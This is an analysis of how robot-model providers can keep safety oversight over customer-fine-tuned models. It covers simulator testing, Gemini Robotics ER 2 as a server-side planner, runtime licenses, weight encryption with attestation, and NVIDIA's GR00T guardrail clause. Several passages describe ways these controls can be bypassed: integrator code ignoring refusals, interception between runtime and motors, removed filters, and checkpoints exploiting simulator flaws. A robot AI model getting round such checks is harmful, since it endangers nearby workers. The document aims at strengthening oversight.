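World models have become good at ranking robot models. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced RoboArena, a benchmark in which several institutions compare general-purpose models on real robots. Across eight models, the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, where 1 would be perfect. This took about 100 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six models on 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates.

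These results are impressive, but a provider deciding whether to release a checkpoint needs to know that checkpoint's failure rate, which a high correlation doesn't establish. A simulator that reported half of every model's real failure rate would still correlate perfectly with real-world tests.

When simulators are wrong, they tend to overestimate how often a robot model succeeds. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), robot models scored slightly higher in the simulator than in reality on three of four tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier world models often generated video of a successful grasp where the robot had missed. The trend line for those world models' scores would assign a success rate of about 9% to a robot model that never succeeded. DreamTrue's method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against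 a conventional simulator rather than physical robots. An error of seven points is still far too large for a test meant to support a claim of "below 1%".

Physical contact is particularly hard to simulate. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its world model reproduced the arm's movements well but struggled to show realistic interaction with objects. This weakness matters for safety tests because robots mostly injure people through physical contact.

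A customer's tuned model is also harder to evaluate in simulation than the models on a leaderboard. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, cautions that a simulator adjusted to familiar checkpoints may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Fine-tuning on a new gripper in a new building would produce such a checkpoint. The simulator might need recordings from that building before anyone could trust its scores.

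Moreover, these comparisons all measure task completion, so a run can count as a success even if the arm strikes a bystander before packing the box. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets a better target, which is for a world model to preserve a robot model's "risk profile" as well as its ranking and success rate. But its main measure of agreement is still the correlation between simulated and real success rates.

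Providers could combine simulated runs with fewer real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) seeks confidence intervals that stay valid when most runs are simulated. The savings are modest so far. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method of this kind that reduces the number of real trials by at most a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, and not at all when they are unrelated. Even if tests for rare failures could also be cut by a quarter, 50 robot-hours would fall only to about 37.

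On this evidence, simulation is more useful for rejecting a checkpoint than for approving one. If the tuned model drives the arm into a simulated person in one run out of twenty, the provider has good reason to hold the model back and look at the recordings. If the model passes every run, the provider has ruled out little more than gross errors such as hitting the table.

### Whether the provider or the integrator should test

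The main argument for having the provider test the tuned model is timing. The provider can withhold the checkpoint without putting anyone at risk before the customer downloads it, but can't recall it afterwards. It also has the computers to run thousands of simulations and no production deadline to meet. Because it sees many customers' jobs, it might notice that a certain kind of training data regularly makes the arm move too fast, which an integrator with one robot would probably put down to bad luck.

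The argument for leaving the test to the integrator is that the provider would be testing a different system from the one deployed. The integrator knows the gripper, the floor plan and the workers' habits, and also has legal duties to test the finished machine. Even two robots of the same type can behave differently. *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* describes replaying demonstrations on several physical robots because of small differences in calibration and mechanical tolerances. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations in addition to its 13 categories, even though the models it offers for this kind of fine-tuning only produce text. A hurried integrator might also treat the provider's approval as a substitute for testing on site.

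The second argument is stronger on whether a robot is safe to work near people, because nobody can answer that without the real robot in the room where it will work. But it doesn't count against a provider's test that can only reject checkpoints, not certify them as safe. A checkpoint that exceeds the customer's own speed limit in simulation is bad in any room, and the integrator is better off learning this before installation.

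A provider could also get results from the real robot without owning it. DeepMind's testers can have a tuned model served to their robot before they download it. If served models run on DeepMind's machines, as seems likely, DeepMind could require a set number of supervised runs with nobody within the robot's reach, and release the checkpoint only after seeing the results. DeepMind would have its own record of the camera images and commands, so it wouldn't have to rely on the integrator's account. The site would need a network connection during the test, and network delay might make the robot slower than it would be offline.

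## Safety checks that stay outside the fine-tuned model

A provider can also let the integrator fine-tune the VLA freely while keeping a separate safety check on the provider's own servers. Another model there must approve each task before the robot starts it. The integrator never holds that model's weights, so fine-tuning the VLA doesn't change the check. The main example is Gemini Robotics ER 2, an embodied reasoning model of the kind DeepMind recommends to its on-device testers.

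### How one instruction passes through ER 2

Google DeepMind doesn't select users of ER 2 the way it selects testers of its VLA models. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) announced that developers could use the model through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, and that business customers could use it in a private preview on Google's platform. Google DeepMind applies its ordinary Gemini API or Google Cloud terms and requires no particular hardware or software, so a customer doesn't have to show Google that the robot has a working controller or an emergency stop.

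Google built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and trained it further on robotics reasoning. It takes in text, images, video and audio but returns only text. To move a robot, it writes a tool call, a line of text that names a function and fills in its inputs. The developer declares beforehand which functions it can call, such as a VLA, a navigation program or a stop command.

Suppose a worker tells a two-armed robot to pack everything on a bench that holds spare parts and a leaking bottle of drain cleaner. The integrator has tuned the VLA itself and connected it to ER 2.

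| Step | Where it happens | What could keep the bottle out of the box |
|---|---|---|
| A program sends the instruction and live video to Google | Integrator's computer | A filter on instructions, if the integrator wrote one |
| ER 2 plans the task | Google's servers | ER 2 can skip the bottle, refuse the task or ask the worker |
| The program receives a tool call, such as "put the white bottle in the box" | Integrator's computer | Fixed rules that discard certain calls, if the integrator wrote them |
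| The VLA turns the call into movements | Robot or a computer nearby | Nothing, since the VLA can't decline |
| The controller carries out the movements | Robot | Nothing, as long as speed, force and position stay within limits |
| ER 2 follows the video as the arm moves | Google's servers | ER 2 can call a stop function, if the integrator declared one |

Google controls ER 2's planning and monitoring. The integrator controls everything else, including the program in the middle, which could ignore a refusal.

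That program is a good place for further checks. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists several research systems that work there. Safety Chip compares proposed actions with rules about what may happen and when, blocks violations and asks for a new plan. Another system, built for pouring, validates the inputs of a tool call, then checks whether the motion is feasible. CORE works further down, identifying safety regions in the camera image and filtering the controller's commands accordingly. Fine-tuning the VLA doesn't change any of these checks, but an integrator that installs them can also remove them, so they give the provider no control.

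### What DeepMind has tested

DeepMind tests its planners with the ASIMOV series of benchmarks. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, describes the three parts of the 2025 version, ASIMOV-2.0. The first tested whether a model could assess how badly someone might get hurt in a described or pictured situation. The second tested whether it stayed within the force and reach limits of a particular robot body, and the third tested whether it could detect a danger developing in a video. When models had to combine a robot's limits with physics and images, all the major ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time.

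Those models are more than a year old and predate ER 2. The figure still shows how hard the job was for the best models of 2025, and why a provider shouldn't assume that a model good at conversation will also respect a payload limit.

ASIMOV-Agentic, which DeepMind introduced with ER 2 in July 2026, tests a model that directs a VLA. According to Hansen and Xu, it covers four abilities: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person for clarification. In the drain cleaner example, a good planner would leave the bottle on the bench, or at least ask about it. If someone then reached into the box, the planner would stop the arm.

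DeepMind also ran two narrower tests. Safety Instruction Following measures how well a model follows physical constraints while reasoning, and Human Proximity measures how well it detects people. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat its predecessor ER 1.6 and other frontier models on both tests. They also found that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. DeepMind covers ASIMOV-Agentic in more detail in a separate safety report.

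An integrator needs to know how often ER 2 misses a person, at what distance and in what light, not only that it scores better than last year's model. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim that it misses fewer than one approach in a thousand would require 3,000 varied approaches without a miss. It would also help to know how often the robot stops for no reason, because a crew that loses an hour a day to false alarms will be tempted to disconnect the planner.

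EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives Google's own figures for jailbreak resistance, which are 82% for ER 2 and 99.5% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. A provider that keeps the planner on its servers can switch every customer to a better one as soon as it has one, which it can't do with a VLA on an offline robot. This may be a problem for the integrator, because a robot that passed its site tests in spring could be using a different planner by autumn.

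*ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behavior but doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a given robot may do at a given site. This criticism supports *ARC*'s own proposal, which includes two further layers to fill these gaps, but the gaps are real. ER 2 could get a perfect score and still lack information about the site, such as when the cleaning crew comes through.

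### What the planner can miss

Hansen and Xu describe tests of ER 2's tool use in which the planner directed a real VLA, a simulated VLA or a person steering the robot remotely. A skilled person will usually carry out the planner's call correctly, so most failures in that setup must come from the planner. ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 in all three. But a customer's tuned VLA may follow instructions less faithfully than a person or DeepMind's own VLA. If it was tuned on a hundred demonstrations in which every object on the bench goes into the box, it may also pack a bottle that ER 2 told it to leave.

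The planner also has little control over how the robot moves. ER 2 approves a task before the motion begins and never checks the individual motor commands. It could approve a sensible instruction such as "cut the tape," and the tuned VLA could then swing the knife through the space where a coworker reaches. ER 2 can only react to the video once the knife is already moving.

DeepMind's video tests give some idea of how closely ER 2 can follow a task. In one test, the model had to place each frame in the correct fifth of the task. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In another, it had to find the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. These are good results for deciding when to start the next step. But an arm moving at half a metre per second travels nearly 50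 centimetres in 0.96 seconds, so a planner with that error shouldn't decide when the arm must stop to avoid someone's hand.

Google DeepMind doesn't ask anyone to rely on ER 2 in this way. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. If a planner misses 10% of hazards and a controller misses 20%, only 2% get past both, provided that their misses are unrelated. But the controller misses every hazard of the drain cleaner type, because nothing about the movement is wrong. The planner is the only safeguard against those hazards, so the overall failure rate is the same as the planner's.

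The controller and its sensors protect people who walk too close to the robot more reliably than ER 2 does. Parada describes stopping safely near people as a key requirement in safety standards for robots that work alongside them. Yet Google DeepMind warns that its models' ability to stop is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system." Safety-rated equipment, such as a laser scanner that cuts power to the arm, has a known and very low rate of dangerous failure. ER 2 has no such rating, and Google bans safety-critical uses, so customers may not treat it as if it had one. The ban also makes it awkward for Google to require ER 2 as a safety measure, because Google tells customers not to depend on it.

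### How long a remote stop takes

A check on a distant server adds delay. The video has to reach Google, the model has to process it, and the tool call has to come back before the controller can brake. If a person walks toward the robot at speed *v* while the arm moves toward the person at speed *u*, and the whole loop takes *t* seconds, they need a distance of at least

*d* = (*v* + *u*) × *t* + *b*,

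where *b* is the distance they cover while the arm brakes. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, an arm speed of 0.5 and a delay of one second, the gap has to be 2.1 metres plus the braking distance. At three seconds it is 6.3 metres, which is more than many work cells have. A sensor wired to the robot that reacts in a tenth of a second needs 21 centimetres.

Hansen and Xu don't report how long this loop takes. The 0.96 seconds above measures how far ER 2's answer was from the true moment in the video, not how long it took to answer. They report that ER 2 works four times as fast as much larger models with similar accuracy, and that it runs on Google's Live API, a two-way stream designed for tasks where delay matters. ER 2 can also plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which removes the pauses between steps.

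Other systems that run outside the robot have been slow. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips and issued one to three commands a second. GPT-6 Astra, the general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on robots controlled by language models, attributes the slowness to both slow thinking and limited internet speed, so a faster connection would solve only part of the problem.

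The connection can also fail, and ER 2 is least usable for the customers who most want an on-device VLA. An integrator with a patchy connection could program the robot to stop whenever it receives nothing from the planner for, say, two seconds. This would be safe in most cases, but not if the robot is holding a heavy part above someone. It would also halt the production line at every network fault. Google's terms for ER 2 leave the choice to the integrator, who may well prefer to keep the robot running.

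### General language models that move the robot themselves

In the second half of 2026, general-purpose language models became good enough to control robots without a VLA for some tasks. The integrator connects the robot's cameras and controls through an API to a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the model controls the arm directly. The provider keeps all the weights and could refuse a single movement as well as a whole task. This gives the provider much finer control than it would have if its model only planned the task and called somebody else's VLA.

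Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The language models attempted ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model first practiced in five scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

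GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes that involved playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and in 31 of the other 70. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In the navigation episodes, every model reached its goal every time without moving a package.

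Results on physical robots support the same conclusion. In a separate test with robot arms, Astra scored 79, Sol scored 78 and Fable 5.2 scored 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, 30 times each, and had people mark grasping errors and collisions. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), Astra completed 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

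Until recently, the sensible arrangement seemed to be a language model supervising a specialized model. Anthropic tested models older than GPT-6 Astra and found that they mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A simulated contest in October 2026 also fits this pattern. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models followed instructions and understood space better than specialized ones, but all four lost to a specialized model at jobs like opening doors and pouring. By late November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second on its index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

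They are still slow and expensive. In one set of RoboColiseum tasks, runs averaged 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions, or nearly two minutes per decision including the movement in between. Playground projects that, if progress continues at the rate seen since September, the best system a year from now will complete 90% of the hardest tasks in a major test on physical robots. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12. That might be a fair price for cleaning up a chemical spill, but it is too much for packing a box in a warehouse, so a tuned VLA on the robot will probably remain the better buy for repetitive work for a while.

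The practice rounds in Artificial Analysis' test show another way to adapt a model to a job. The model improves through notes and code, and the customer doesn't change its weights. If this works well enough, many integrators won't need fine-tuning, and the provider won't have to worry about how fine-tuning affects the model's caution.

The provider can still lose control through what the model produces. Code that the model wrote for one robot might later run without the model and without the provider monitoring it. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate training data and simulated environments. An integrator could use these to train a small VLA, then disconnect from OpenAI and run the VLA offline. A Princeton researcher told Williams that Astra is far too large to run on a robot, and that a robot would probably still need its own small model in case the connection fails.

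### Contracts that require approved software or hardware

A provider that gives customers a model's weights can still require them to run the weights only in certain software or on certain machines. NVIDIA does this in its 2025 Community Model License, a general model license separate from the Open Model License that matters for GR00T. Customers may download, modify and redistribute the models it covers, but to use them in production they need NVIDIA's own runtime, the software that loads and runs the weights, which comes with a paid subscription. Under the license, fine-tuning a model does not remove this requirement.

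Every output of the model passes through the runtime, so the runtime could include a safety check. For a VLA, the check could compare each movement with limits on speed and workspace, discard dangerous movements and keep a log. It would be separate from the weights and would work without a network. It would need an accurate description of the robot, which the integrator would have to supply for a new arm or gripper.

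NVIDIA doesn't mention a safety check of this kind in the license. The runtime requirement looks mainly like a way to sell subscriptions, and its exceptions support this reading. Customers don't need the runtime for models that NVIDIA designates for its RTX graphics cards, if the models run on a PC or workstation that doesn't serve multiple users. They also don't need it for certain listed models that run locally on a user's device as part of an application. A robot with its own computer might qualify for the second exception if its model were on the list. The exceptions make commercial sense, but they would exempt some of the machines where a local safety check would matter most.

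Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service* come closer to tying access to safety. Intrinsic, which started at Alphabet, sells software for programming industrial robots, and the terms cover IntrinsicOS, which runs on the customer's equipment. Customers may install it only on approved hardware and on the number of machines they have ordered. They must let each machine contact Intrinsic at least once a month so that Intrinsic can confirm the software is current and the customer is following the terms. If a machine does not make contact, Intrinsic may suspend its access.

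Intrinsic also requires customers to install critical updates, including those that address a risk of injury, within 15 days. If a customer misses the deadline, Intrinsic may suspend the service or install the update itself. Integrators must pass this condition on to the firms that buy the finished robots, along with Intrinsic's right to suspend their service. In all the other cases above, a provider that found a dangerous fault in software it had already handed over could only ask customers to fix it.

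The customer must also test its system on the actual equipment, detect malfunctions, train its staff, warn people near the robot and revise its procedures after an incident. Intrinsic makes these safety duties part of a binding contract, whereas DeepMind's public model cards only recommend safeguards. Intrinsic's terms do not provide for it to inspect this work before the robot starts, and they make the integrator solely responsible for claims from customers and third parties.

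These powers work slowly and can disrupt production. A robot that packs a box a minute for eight hours a day could pack 7,200 boxes in 15 days while running with a known fault. Suspending the service can halt a whole production line, and a forced update from Intrinsic may change how a robot moves before the integrator has retested it. The terms also don't describe any check on individual movements, so a bad swing of the arm between updates would go unnoticed unless the integrator's own safeguards caught it.

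A VLA provider could adopt the monthly check-in by supplying weights that stop working unless the robot connects every 30 days. This would suit a warehouse with poor reception much better than a planner that needs a constant video stream. The provider could then withdraw a faulty checkpoint within a month, or refuse to renew access for a firm that had removed the safety layers. But it would only find out about the removal if the robot could accurately report what software it was running.

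### Encrypted weights and hardware attestation

A contract can require a particular runtime, but anyone with unencrypted weights can load them into a different program. To prevent this, a provider would encrypt the weights and use hardware attestation, which verifies what software a chip is running.

When the robot starts, a protected part of its chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The provider's server sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on a list of approved versions. The chip then decrypts the weights only in memory that other programs can't read. If the integrator deletes the safety check from the runtime, the fingerprint changes and the server doesn't send the decryption key. The robot needs a connection for this exchange but could then work offline until the decryption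 key expires, perhaps after a month.

Customers can't fine-tune encrypted weights they can't read, so the provider would have to run the training job and return an encrypted checkpoint. DeepMind already has most of this process, since its testers upload demonstrations and download the result. NVIDIA's customers train on their own computers, so they would have to let NVIDIA run the training or do it inside a protected environment as well.

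Attestation shows that the approved software is running, not that the software is safe or that its speed limits suit the room. Unless the controller accepts only signed commands, someone could still place a second computer between the runtime and the motors and change the commands. The owner has the robot in the building and as much time as they like to open it up. A customer who finds these checks too much trouble can also choose a robot model with open weights.

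No provider discussed here advertises a robot model that ships with encrypted weights and attestation. NVIDIA forbids customers to bypass encryption or authentication in models under the Community Model License, but the license doesn't state that any model has either. DeepMind doesn't specify in its public documentation what form a tester's checkpoint takes. For now, an integrator with a VLA's ordinary weights can run them without the provider's check, and the provider has to rely on the license to prevent this.

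## NVIDIA's licenses for GR00T and the clause on safety guardrails

The license for GR00T N1.7 contains a guardrail clause, which ends a user's rights if they remove or weaken a safety measure in the model. NVIDIA has changed its terms several times since the first GR00T, so users' rights depend on which weights they hold.

### From research-only weights to commercial use

NVIDIA released GR00T N1 in March 2025 for research only. In *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the user park10 asked whether a fine-tuned GR00T could run industrial robots. NVIDIA answered that it couldn't yet because of the licenses on the pre-training data, and called this "a data issue, not a license choice." NVIDIA didn't cite safety, although the ban did more to keep GR00T out of factories than any safety term since. In *Clarification on GR00T License*, another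 user asked whether they could even show a business partner reports on their fine-tuning research.

N1.5 followed in June 2025. Its model card first described it as ready for commercial and non-commercial use, but youliangt later removed the mention of commercial use in the commit *Update README.md*. An integrator who read the card before this correction could have started building a product on weights it had no right to sell.

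NVIDIA's model card for N1.6, *GR00T-N1.6-3B*, gives the license as the "Nvidia License" and lists startups and companies among the expected users. The card's supplement, *Explainability*, gives it as the "NSCL V1 License."

NVIDIA added commercial rights with N1.7 on April 17, 2026. It told users in its forum announcement, *EARLY ACCESS*, that the release "removes the licensing barrier for moving to deployment." But in its notes on the code, NVIDIA promised production deployment with commercial support only at general release and warned that stability guarantees were limited until then.

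| Version | License on the weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| N1 (March 2025) | NVIDIA License | No |
| N1.5 (June 2025) | NVIDIA License | No |
| N1.6 | NVIDIA License, also given as NSCL V1 | Apparently not |
| N1.7 (April 2026) | NVIDIA Open Model License | Yes |
| GR00T 2 (announced November 2026) | Not announced | Not announced |

A model licensed for commercial use may still be unfit for some commercial jobs. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7* describes a version of GR00T for surgical robots as ready for commercial use but not intended for clinical deployment or patient care.

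### Code under Apache 2.0, weights under other terms

NVIDIA publishes the GR00T code under Apache 2.0, a common open-source license, and the weights under its own terms. Users have found this confusing. In the thread *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, hrayo712 asked why GitHub listed N1.7 under Apache 2.0 but its model card listed the Open Model License, and the thread shows no reply. NVIDIA itself wrote on its developer blog that the model came under the "permissive Apache 2.0 license."

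The blog post most likely applied the code's license to the whole package. NVIDIA's *License* page for a related GR00T project places the source code under Apache 2.0 and the trained weights under the Open Model License.

The difference could have serious consequences for an integrator. Apache 2.0 has no guardrail clause or ethics terms, and it requires users to cover the developer's liability only if they choose to offer their own warranty. A firm that relied on the blog post could unknowingly break the conditions of the license on the card that comes with the weights, so it would be safer to follow that license.

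### Whether GR00T 2 is out

NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 on November 9, 2026. It is a world action model, which predicts what the cameras will see next together with the robot's movements. 易 (2026) reported in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that NVIDIA planned to release the weights, code and an adaptation recipe in December. On November 18, Maldonado (2026) noted in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that the weights still had no license.

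The GR00T 2 weights do not seem to have been released by December 7. *NVIDIA Open Models Invite Researchers to Break Ground Across Fields* (Liu, 2026), a post from that day, linked to the Hugging Face download page for a smaller NVIDIA robot model but only to a research page for GR00T 2.

Its most likely license is OpenMDW-1.1. The Linux Foundation (2026), which publishes that license, announced in May that NVIDIA would use it for future releases of GR00T and three other model families. NVIDIA has used the license for Cosmos 3, its model for simulating the physical world, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*. *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models* explains that OpenMDW covers a model's weights, documentation, training data and output, whereas Apache 2.0 was written for software.

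The Linux Foundation calls OpenMDW permissive. Permissive licenses usually let people use and change a work for any purpose as long as they keep its notices, so a guardrail clause would be unusual in one. If NVIDIA chooses OpenMDW for GR00T 2, the guardrail clause will probably not apply to the new weights, though it would still bind users of N1.7.

Some firms already have GR00T 2. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, Nexuni is testing it on laundry and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial work. MicroAGI has trained it further to swap network cables. So for now NVIDIA, like DeepMind, is working with selected partners, although NVIDIA plans to publish the weights.

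### How little data GR00T 2 needs

NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. Without demonstrations, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts on average, according to 易, and completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, according to Docca. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. Recording the five demonstrations took less than three minutes.

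The model can also learn tasks from recordings of people or of a hand-held gripper. In one test, a robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it, succeeding 65% of the time when all the demonstrations of the task came from humans. In another, a robot arm assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after training on recordings from a hand-held gripper. In both cases, the model still needed some general movement data from the robot itself.

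N1.7 needed far more demonstrations than GR00T 2. NVIDIA collected about 400 in simulation for its tutorial on moving an apple to a plate, and 402 on a real Unitree G1 humanoid for a published checkpoint that does the same task. The figures show how few demonstrations fine-tuning now needs, but they don't measure how much the model has improved, because the GR00T 2 tasks were different.

Testing hasn't sped up as much as data collection. With GR00T 2, a firm could record the training data for a new job in three minutes, but the 300 runs without a failure that support a failure rate below 1% would still take five hours at one minute a run. A firm that changes jobs twice a day would be tempted to skip the tests.

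### Three versions of the terms

NVIDIA has published two relevant versions of its Open Model License and a separate Open Model Agreement with a confusingly similar name.

| | Open Model License, April 2025 | Open Model License, October 2025 | Open Model Agreement, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User weakens a guardrail | Rights end | Rights end unless a similar guardrail replaces it | No such clause |
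| User sues over copyright or patents in the model | Rights end | Rights end | Rights end |
| NVIDIA can change the terms | To meet legal requirements | To meet legal requirements | No such right |
| Trustworthy AI terms | Apply | Apply | Absent |
| User covers claims against NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under terms NVIDIA set in April 2025, a user's rights ended automatically if they bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model. The same sentence covered encryption, authentication and any "technical limitation." It had no exception, so a firm would have lost its license even for replacing a crude safety filter with a much better one.

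NVIDIA (2025) fixed this in October 2025. A user now loses the license only if they weaken a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case." The N1.7 model card doesn't give a license version, but the October text was presumably in force when the model came out.

The Open Model Agreement is much looser. It grants a license that is irrevocable unless the user brings certain copyright or patent suits (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA published the agreement on April 2, two weeks before it released N1.7, but still put N1.7 under the license with the guardrail clause.

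On July 1, however, NVIDIA used the looser agreement for its apple-moving checkpoint, according to NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026). That checkpoint is a fine-tuned N1.7, so a model derived from N1.7 is now available without the clause. The loophole may be limited, because NVIDIA exported the checkpoint in a format for running the model, which makes it a poor starting point for further training. The release also doesn't change the terms for the base model that integrators fine-tune. NVIDIA chose this agreement five weeks after the OpenMDW announcement, so that announcement isn't a reliable guide to the license for GR00T 2.

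### What counts as a guardrail "contained in the Model"

The clause against bypassing guardrails covers only those "contained in the Model," and N1.7 may not contain any. In the N1.7 model card, NVIDIA makes users responsible for "implementing guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms" before they deploy the model.

NVIDIA gave similar warnings with earlier versions. In the *Safety & Security* sheet for N1.6, NVIDIA states that the model is not tested or intended for mission-critical uses that require functional safety, meaning that the machine must stay safe or stop safely when a part fails. Anyone who uses it that way does so at their own risk and must add the necessary guardrails. The *Safety & Security* sheet for Cosmos 3 is stricter and bars using the model as the sole basis for life-critical control without further safeguards and testing of the whole system.

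These warnings seem to conflict with the launch post for N1.7, in which NVIDIA called the model "factory-floor ready." Both can be true if the integrator adds safety-rated sensors and a controller. NVIDIA itself offers equipment for this. NVIDIA says its Halos system for robotics works outside the robot model, using software to collect hardware errors and pass them to a dedicated safety processor.

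NVIDIA uses the name "guardrail" for distinct pieces of software. *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, for example, is a separate model with four components that moderates prompts for video generation. This supports a narrow reading of the clause, in which a guardrail is something a user could identify and switch off.

The license can also be read more broadly, because it defines the model to include software, parameters and configuration files, and "technical limitation" is a loose term. If NVIDIA used a configuration file to cap the size of each movement, the cap would probably count as a technical limitation. Taken literally, the term could also cover the list of robots that the model accepts, but NVIDIA publishes instructions for adding new robots, so it can't sensibly treat adding one as a breach.

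The definition covers only material that NVIDIA shares under the Open Model License, which creates another gap because the code and weights have separate licenses. If NVIDIA put a speed check in its GitHub code, a user could argue that Apache 2.0 lets them delete it. NVIDIA could avoid the dispute by shipping the check with the weights and listing in the model card everything it regards as a guardrail. The list would take little work to write, and integrators would know what they had to keep.

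### Fine-tuning that makes the model less cautious

Suppose N1.7 tends to slow down when a hand comes near the gripper. A firm fine-tunes it on 400 recordings of box packing with nobody else in view, and the model no longer slows down. The firm didn't intend this and doesn't notice.

NVIDIA could argue that the firm lost its license during an ordinary training run by reducing "the efficacy of" a guardrail. The clause doesn't require intent, and the firm hasn't replaced the guardrail.

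The firm has the better case. A tendency spread across three billion parameters is hard to call a guardrail, particularly if NVIDIA never documented it. The license expressly allows users to modify the model, and NVIDIA supplies the command for doing so. In its tutorial, that command freezes the language model and retrains the vision and motor parts, where a learned reaction to a nearby hand might well be stored. If such retraining counted as a breach, almost any customer could lose its license by following the tutorial.

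The firm would also have trouble detecting the change. The tutorial's evaluation reports how often the task succeeded and how often the object moved, but not how close the arm came to anyone. NVIDIA listed avoiding collisions with other objects among its performance metrics for N1.6, so it could add a similar measure to the tutorial.

The guardrail clause therefore probably doesn't cover the most common way that fine-tuning makes a robot less safe. NVIDIA could extend the clause by documenting the behavior, supplying a test, such as 100 approaches by a dummy hand, and setting a minimum score for the tuned model. Firms would then at least know what they had to preserve.

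### Removing a filter that came with the model

Suppose instead that NVIDIA ships a future model with a filter that discards any movement toward a person. An integrator deletes the filter after finding that it stops the robot forty times a day, mostly because it misclassifies a coat on a hook as a person.

This clearly breaches both versions of the Open Model License, because the filter is a safety guardrail that came with the model and the integrator disabled it without replacing it. The integrator would immediately lose the right to use the weights. The license doesn't require a warning or allow time to restore the filter.

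The clause also covers settings associated with a guardrail. Lowering the filter's sensitivity until it ignores the coat is a less drastic change, but it might have the same result if the filter also misses some people, so the integrator would do better to move the coat.

If the integrator reinstalled the filter a week later, it would be unclear whether it had regained its rights, because nothing in the license restores them. A cautious firm would ask NVIDIA for written confirmation, but would have to admit the breach to get it. A short grace period for firms that report and fix a problem would give them a reason to disclose it.

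Under the Open Model Agreement, the integrator could delete the filter without losing its license. It might still be liable for an injury under the law or its contracts with customers.

### Replacing the filter with a speed limit

If the integrator deleted the filter and set a speed limit in the low-level controller, it would lose its license under the April 2025 text, however well the limit worked. Under the October text, it would keep the license only if the limit were "substantially similar" to the filter and appropriate for the use.

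A speed limit in the controller is similar to the filter if the filter discarded movements that were too fast. It probably works better, since fine-tuning the VLA can't change the controller. It isn't similar if the filter blocked dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach into a soup pot, because the robot would still follow them, only more slowly.

The filter for movements toward people is a harder case. Suppose the moving part of the arm has a mass of 5 kilograms and the speed limit slows it from 1 metre per second to 0.25. Its kinetic energy, *mv*²/2, falls from 2.5 joules to about 0.16, or one sixteenth. A blow from a padded gripper would then be much less likely to hurt someone. The limit would also protect people the camera can't see, which the filter wouldn't. But the arm could still touch people, and a knife it held could cut them even at low speed.

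The license doesn't explain whether "similar" refers to the method, the hazards covered or the resulting risk. Comparing the risk would make the most sense for robots, because a controller and a neural network can prevent the same injury in different ways. By that test, the speed limit could reasonably count as similar for a padded gripper that packs soft goods, but not for a robot with a knife.

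The integrator makes this decision first, without asking NVIDIA. If NVIDIA disagrees, the dispute goes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, under Delaware law. Before removing the filter, the integrator should therefore record which hazards the filter covered and how the replacement performed against each. It would need much the same record for its own risk assessment.

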